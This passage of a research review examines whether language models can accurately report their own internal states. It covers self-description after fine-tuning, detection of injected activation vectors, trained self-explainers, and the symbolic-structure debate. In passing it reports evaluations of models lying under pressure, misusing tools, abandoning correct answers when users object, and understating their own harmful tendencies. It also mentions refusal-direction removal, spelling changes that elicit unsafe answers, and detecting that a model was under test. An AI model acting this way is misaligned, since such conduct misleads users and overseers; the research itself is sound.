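The last column suggests how a model can describe a change to its weights without reading them. A rank-one change, such as a ROME edit, adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the matrix's output. ROME makes the multiple large for one key and small for the others, but a change that produces a general tendency doesn't have to be so selective. If the multiple is about the same for every input, the change adds about the same vector whether the model is choosing a lottery or describing itself. That vector could make "risky" more likely in both cases.

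If this is right, a model should describe its own behaviour less accurately when that behaviour depends on a trigger, because the vector would be absent when the model answers ordinary questions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier research that found self-descriptions were worse for such behaviours.

The vectors were also specific to each behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues swapped the vectors between the risk and insecure-code experiments, only 10% to 22% of answers matched. So adding just any vector doesn't produce the high scores, but there is no sign of a general ability to describe learned behaviour.

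### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

A model might describe itself correctly because it has learned how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. They also asked the same questions about AI agents in general:

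| Information given | Whose behaviour the question is about | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each answering about itself | 0.35 |

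Asking a model about itself therefore gave no advantage. In one evaluation of how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject, but it did. The frontier models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at identifying their own particular tendencies.

In some evaluations, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so the failure isn't just because all models behave alike. Asking about "you" had one consistent effect, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points.

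These results are compatible with the fine-tuning experiments. Betley and colleagues gave each model one strong tendency that a single word can describe. Blandfort and Pawar asked how behaviour varies between situations, which a vector that is the same in every situation can't capture. When they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, predictions of that behaviour improved, but the training also changed the behaviour and did little to improve predictions of other behaviours.

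### Noticing an added vector

By changing a model's activations, researchers can control the internal state it has to report. In experiments first published in late 2025, Lindsey recorded Claude models' activations just before they answered requests such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. This gave him a vector for each of 50 concepts. He then told a model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added one of the vectors in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

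To succeed, the model had to say that it had noticed something before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it might only have read its own output. It then had to name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was added at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an added vector, none of the publicly released models reported noticing one.

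To check whether the vectors simply made "yes" a more likely answer, Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no". The number of "yes" answers did not increase. The model's reports did depend on the explanation in the prompt. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

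In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that answer, Claude more often replied that it had meant to say the word. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect, so the model must have used its earlier activations as well as the text. But Claude also made up reasons for choosing the word, which shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still describe that state falsely.

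Researchers have since found the effect in open-weight models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B detected added vectors at moderate rates, with no false alarms under the standard prompt. Before post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, Gemma gave answers reporting a detection in about 40% of trials, whether or not a vector had been added. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared with training that made some answers more likely than others.

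The study traced Gemma's detection of added vectors to two groups of features. The first responds to many different vectors and suppresses the second, which normally promotes the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), in which Qwen and Llama models often detected a vector but named the wrong concept.

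Models may detect more than they usually report. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a vector only during an earlier part of the conversation, so Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to rely on what it had stored there. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

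### Altered activations or an unusual prompt

In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were always true or false together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activations unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish these trials from those with altered activations.

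Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect irregularity in general. They also point out that accuracy alone cannot show that a model represents its own states. For example, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is too long might detect most added vectors. The mechanism in Gemma is more complex than this rule, but it could still be detecting unusual activity rather than reporting what the model has stored.

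In other studies, researchers asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. The models could learn to do this from examples in the prompt, but this is weaker evidence that they can read those activations than it first appeared. Singh and colleagues found that linear probes did at least as well using only the input word vectors, before any layer had processed them. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

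Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated many of the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. Only developers can alter the activations of the most promising models, so he argues that it is up to researchers with that access to show that those models are different.

### Training models to explain themselves

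Models can learn to give much better explanations than they give by default. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first ran interventions on a model to obtain correct answers. For example, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed from "France" to "Italy". They then trained a copy of the model, and a different model, to predict such outcomes. For Qwen3-8B, the share of exactly right predictions was:

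| What the explainer predicts | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Effect of removing a hint from a question | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it, but this may be because a model more easily interprets activations similar to its own. In another task, explainers described what activates particular features of Llama 3.1 8B. A judge gave 76 out of 100 to that model's own descriptions, 77 to those of the closely related Llama 3 8B, and 70 to those of Qwen3-8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. A good explainer therefore needs activations similar to those of the model it explains, but it doesn't have to be the same model.

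Studies that compare self-prediction with prediction by another model disagree. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about them did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same kind of test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared explanations and found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) than at predicting other models'.

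Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide better evidence that explanations can depend on the model's own computation. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how it had behaved before the training, with a penalty that limited changes in its behaviour but did not prevent them. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, even though every explanation it was trained on described the old behaviour.

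Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts. Swaps that changed the model's answers more also tended to change its explanations more (correlation 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty). The model probably explains what it would do by reusing the computation that produces its answers. If so, its explanations depend on its own processing, but it may still be using that processing rather than representing it.

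### Topics, tendencies and bindings

None of these studies shows a model reporting a specific binding or relation as something it has stored. Lindsey's vectors each represent a single concept, so adding the vectors for "love" and "pie" would not specify who loves what. He leaves the study of statements to future research. He also leaves open whether models link an internal state to the assistant in particular, rather than to the user.

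The word game comes closer, because "ring" fills the role of "the word I want the user to say". But a vector that made "ring" more likely in general could produce the same answer. The experiment with capitals involves a relation, but an explainer that receives an activation from "Rome" can answer "Italy" using facts about capitals stored in its own weights. All it has to learn is when the replacement will affect the output.

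The closest case is an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described by Lindsey and by Singh and colleagues. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Such a report pairs each attribute with a weight, so it has the form of a set of bindings, not just a general tendency. But Singh and colleagues note that the models might be recalling knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them.

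Recent work at Anthropic describes activations in more detail, but with similar limits. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report better than the rest of its processing, but each pattern corresponds to a single word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can express whole statements, such as that Claude Opus 4.6 was being tested, even when it had not said so. But a separately trained copy writes them, so they are not the original model's own report.

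## Whether these results make neural networks symbol systems

A network can hold and use a binding without being able to report it, so weak self-reports don't settle whether networks are symbol systems. A network might also contain symbolic structure that is only approximate, that it learned rather than started with, or that it didn't need. People who agree that the structure exists can still disagree about whether it makes the network a symbol system.

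### Three positions

McCoy and colleagues describe three positions in the debate. One is eliminativism, the view that neural networks let us drop symbols from theories of thought. On this view, symbolic theories may roughly describe behaviour but misdescribe the processes that produce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland took this view in 1986, and in 2010 McClelland and colleagues called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". According to Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio called in 2015 for new methods to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors".

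The best argument for eliminativism is that much of language doesn't follow discrete rules. "Sing" becomes "sang" and "ring" becomes "rang", but "bring" becomes "brought". Such verbs form loose families, which a network can learn with the same weights it uses for regular verbs.

Implementationalism is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Its defenders include Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus, and its main argument is the argument from systematicity. Recent findings seem to support this view, because training produced codes in language models that look much like roles and fillers, even though nobody designed the models to use them.

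The third position, limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, is that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. Suppose the exact vector for "cats" is (2, 1), and a trained network stores (1.9, 1.2) in one sentence and (2.1, 0.9) in another. The symbol then explains most of the network's behaviour, but some of that behaviour depends on the deviations. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, favour this view and suggest that the deviations might be useful rather than just noise, for example by letting a network combine rules with the statistical side of language.

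### What each position predicts about errors

All three positions allow a network to be right most of the time, so its errors are more informative than its successes. The table pairs each position with the errors it would lead us to expect, and with results that fit it and results that don't:

| Position | Expected errors | A result that fits | A result that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Depend on particular words and their statistics | A small model got 95% of new ABA and ABB prompts right with little sign of a general rule | Moving an adjective to a new role inside GPT-OSS worked 98% of the time |
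| Implementationalism | Affect all fillers alike, or come from noise or lack of memory | A frozen selector answered many questions about facts it had never stored | A small transformer failed on sums with the variable b in second place after it had learned to handle other variables there |
| Limitivism | Near misses that become rarer as the approximation improves | Searches in the middle of a long list often returned a neighbouring item | Larger GPT-3 models were no better at reversing stored facts |

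Eliminativism fits these results worst when taken as a general claim. GPT-OSS followed an edited role even though the word itself stayed in its old place, which we would have little reason to expect if roles were only a loose description. But eliminativism is right about some networks, including small ones that answer correctly by learning about individual tokens.

Implementationalism has trouble explaining why CodeLlama often left out a pill in one box after a pill had been removed from another box in the text. A symbol system that distinguishes the two pills would not make this mistake, and neither noise nor lack of memory explains it well. Implementationalists could reply that CodeLlama implements a cruder symbol system, with a rule against mentioning anything that has been removed. That would save their position, but such a system lacks the kind of systematicity they wanted to explain.

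The pill errors fit limitivism better, since they were about half as common in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, although the two models differ in more than size. McCoy and colleagues also cite their edits to GPT-OSS, which usually worked but sometimes failed. They take this to mean that the model's internal symbols are real but inexact. But an edit can also fail because the formula behind it is inaccurate, so we can't tell from the failures how exact the network is. McCoy and colleagues also found that decoders read sentences better from the formula's vectors than from the model's own, but the formula had the advantage of starting from the actual words.

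Other errors don't look like approximations. For example, the line 1 shortcut in Wu and colleagues' transformer is a different procedure from following the assignments.

Limitivists could answer that the network was not close enough to the limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open what the limit is, and mention infinite training, infinite size, infinite numerical precision and zero noise as candidates. Limitivism fits more of the evidence than the other two positions, but this is partly because it rules out less.

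### Whether a flexible method could find any algorithm

These comparisons assume that the symbolic structure is really in the network, and an old objection in philosophy casts doubt on such claims. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a program if its states correspond to the program's states and follow one another in the same way. Critics replied that this condition is trivial, because almost anything would run almost any program if the correspondence could be chosen freely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes a stricter condition, that changing a state of the system must also have the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the program. Interchange interventions test this condition.

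Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that even this condition can become trivial. Researchers don't usually expect each variable to have its own units, so they convert the activations into new coordinates, exchange some of these between two runs, and convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear conversions, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible conversion is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. Two of these are that different inputs always produce different activations and that the activations at every layer can lead to every possible output.

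Suppose a network adds three numbers by first adding the last two, but a researcher claims that it first adds the first two. If the claim were true, replacing the sum of the first two numbers in (1, 2, 3) with the one from (4, 5, 6) would make the network answer 12. Because every input has its own activations, an unrestricted conversion can act as a lookup table that turns the exchanged coordinates into activations for which the network answers 12. It can also produce the predicted answer for every other pair of inputs, so the false claim passes every test.

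This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The supposed variable was whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Nonlinear conversions gave a perfect match even in untrained language models with random weights, while linear conversions came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

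Testing on new fillers helps expose a false match. A conversion trained on one set of names matched poorly when tested on different names, as one would expect of a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues ran a similar check by withholding pairs of roles and fillers when they fitted their formula. They fitted it only to reproduce the network's vectors, so the success of the edits is separate evidence.

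Restricting the conversion to linear ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model in which one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on the verb, while another direction determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". Let the gender number be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb number −0.5 for "is" and 0.5 for "are". The activations are then (−1, −0.5) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman next to the counter". If a researcher exchanges only the part that lies along the diagonal (1, 1), the activations for the man become

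(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

and the model writes "are". It looks as though the subject's gender controls the verb, but the exchange itself has turned a difference in gender into a change of number. In this example ordinary sentences reveal the mistake, because the unedited model writes "is" after both subjects. The researchers found such false features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a successful intervention is necessary for showing that a network uses a feature, but not sufficient.

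Some of the main results on binding are less vulnerable to this problem, because the researchers did not search for a direction that would make the exchange succeed. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between binding IDs by averaging over texts, and Yang and colleagues copied the entire outputs of attention heads.

### Regular codes and new combinations

Networks often failed to handle new combinations in two well-known tests, though we might expect this to be easy if they represent roles and fillers separately. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network must turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, and the test includes commands such as "jump twice". The recurrent networks of the time nearly always failed this version. In COGS, the source of Kim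 and Linzen's "hedgehog" example, a network must produce a formal representation of a sentence's meaning, and the training data have similar gaps.

Yet networks can have regular codes on these same tasks. In 2020, Paul Soulos and colleagues applied DISCOVER to recurrent networks trained on SCAN and successfully used the resulting formula to edit the networks' activations.

McCoy and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that regular codes may cover only familiar combinations. This fits the small transformer that Exoo and colleagues studied, which learned to use variables in new positions one at a time. But it can't apply to every network, because Li and Webb's models with large vocabularies could use tokens in new roles.

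Better architectures alone did not make networks generalise systematically. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that even perfectly systematic training data don't do so. Meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small problems, each with its own examples and test questions, has worked better. If the questions require combining elements of the examples in new ways, the network learns to do this. Griffiths and colleagues also regard language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt as a form of meta-learning.

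They find the evidence on large language models more encouraging. These models can, for instance, write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. But a change in capitalisation or spelling can still lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request, which a systematic reasoner would not do.

SCAN and COGS are hard to apply to such models. A language model's original training data probably contained "jump twice" and sentences with hedgehogs as objects many times, so leaving them out of a later round of training doesn't make them new to the model. A comparable test would need invented words or control over all of the model's training data.

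### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the success of neural networks, using David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how. Similarly, a computational-level explanation of thought describes the problem a mind solves and the ideal solution. An algorithmic-level explanation describes the processes and representations the mind uses to approximate that solution.

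Much of the evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level came from behaviour. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences that nobody has said before and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do similar things. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that such behaviour is therefore no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols internally.

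Human errors support the same conclusion. Knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. On some tasks, networks trained by meta-learning also capture the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models.

Griffiths and colleagues still consider symbols important at the computational level. All the networks they discuss were trained on data from symbolic systems, which they take to include natural language, computer code and mathematics. Training rewards a network for approximating these systems, so a symbolic description helps explain the network's behaviour whatever its internal processes are.

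Evidence from inside networks complicates the argument made by Griffiths and colleagues. If Llama continues an ABA pattern by using a variable that stands for "the first item", its success is not an example of symbol-like behaviour without symbols. Such behaviour could then still be a sign of symbolic structure, in people as well as in networks. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, saying that the case for symbols at the algorithmic level needs either new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. McCoy, one of the five authors, later published evidence of that kind in the 2026 study of DISCOVER.

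Symbolic training data are also not enough by themselves, since Li and Webb's models needed varied prompts as well as exact rules.

These results count against the idea that symbolic structure has to be innate. The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied have no built-in step that binds fillers to roles by tensor product, so the structure very likely came from training. This doesn't show that children acquire it the same way. Human learners need an estimated 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions, and models trained on human-sized amounts of text are much worse at language. McCoy and colleagues accept that learning from so little data may require a built-in disposition towards symbols.

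### Whether success requires symbols

Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models did well on a narrow task without learning a general rule, but models trained on more varied data learned one. Implementationalists may therefore be right about tasks with enough variety, even if their view does not hold for all tasks.

Marcus defends a different claim, that AI needs symbolic programs outside the network. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the view that scaling alone is enough. They point to large models' persistent problems with reliable reasoning and argue that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising way forward.

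Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example. Its leaked source code centres on a 3,167-line file made up largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points. He infers that Anthropic would not trust a language model alone with this part of the work, and says that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic components, not scaling.

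Marcus (2026) makes a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with Claude's help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he calls the result amazing but stresses that it took months of human guidance and depended on the symbolic system Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Few other fields have anything like these resources, so he doubts the method will carry over to them.

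We can't infer from either example what Claude's activations contain. Human mathematicians also use Lean, and nobody concludes from this that they have no symbols in their heads. The examples are more relevant to whether a network applies rules exactly. Lean rejects invalid steps in a proof, and a network that applied the rules of logic exactly would never write one. But people write invalid steps too, so inexactness alone doesn't distinguish neural networks from human minds.
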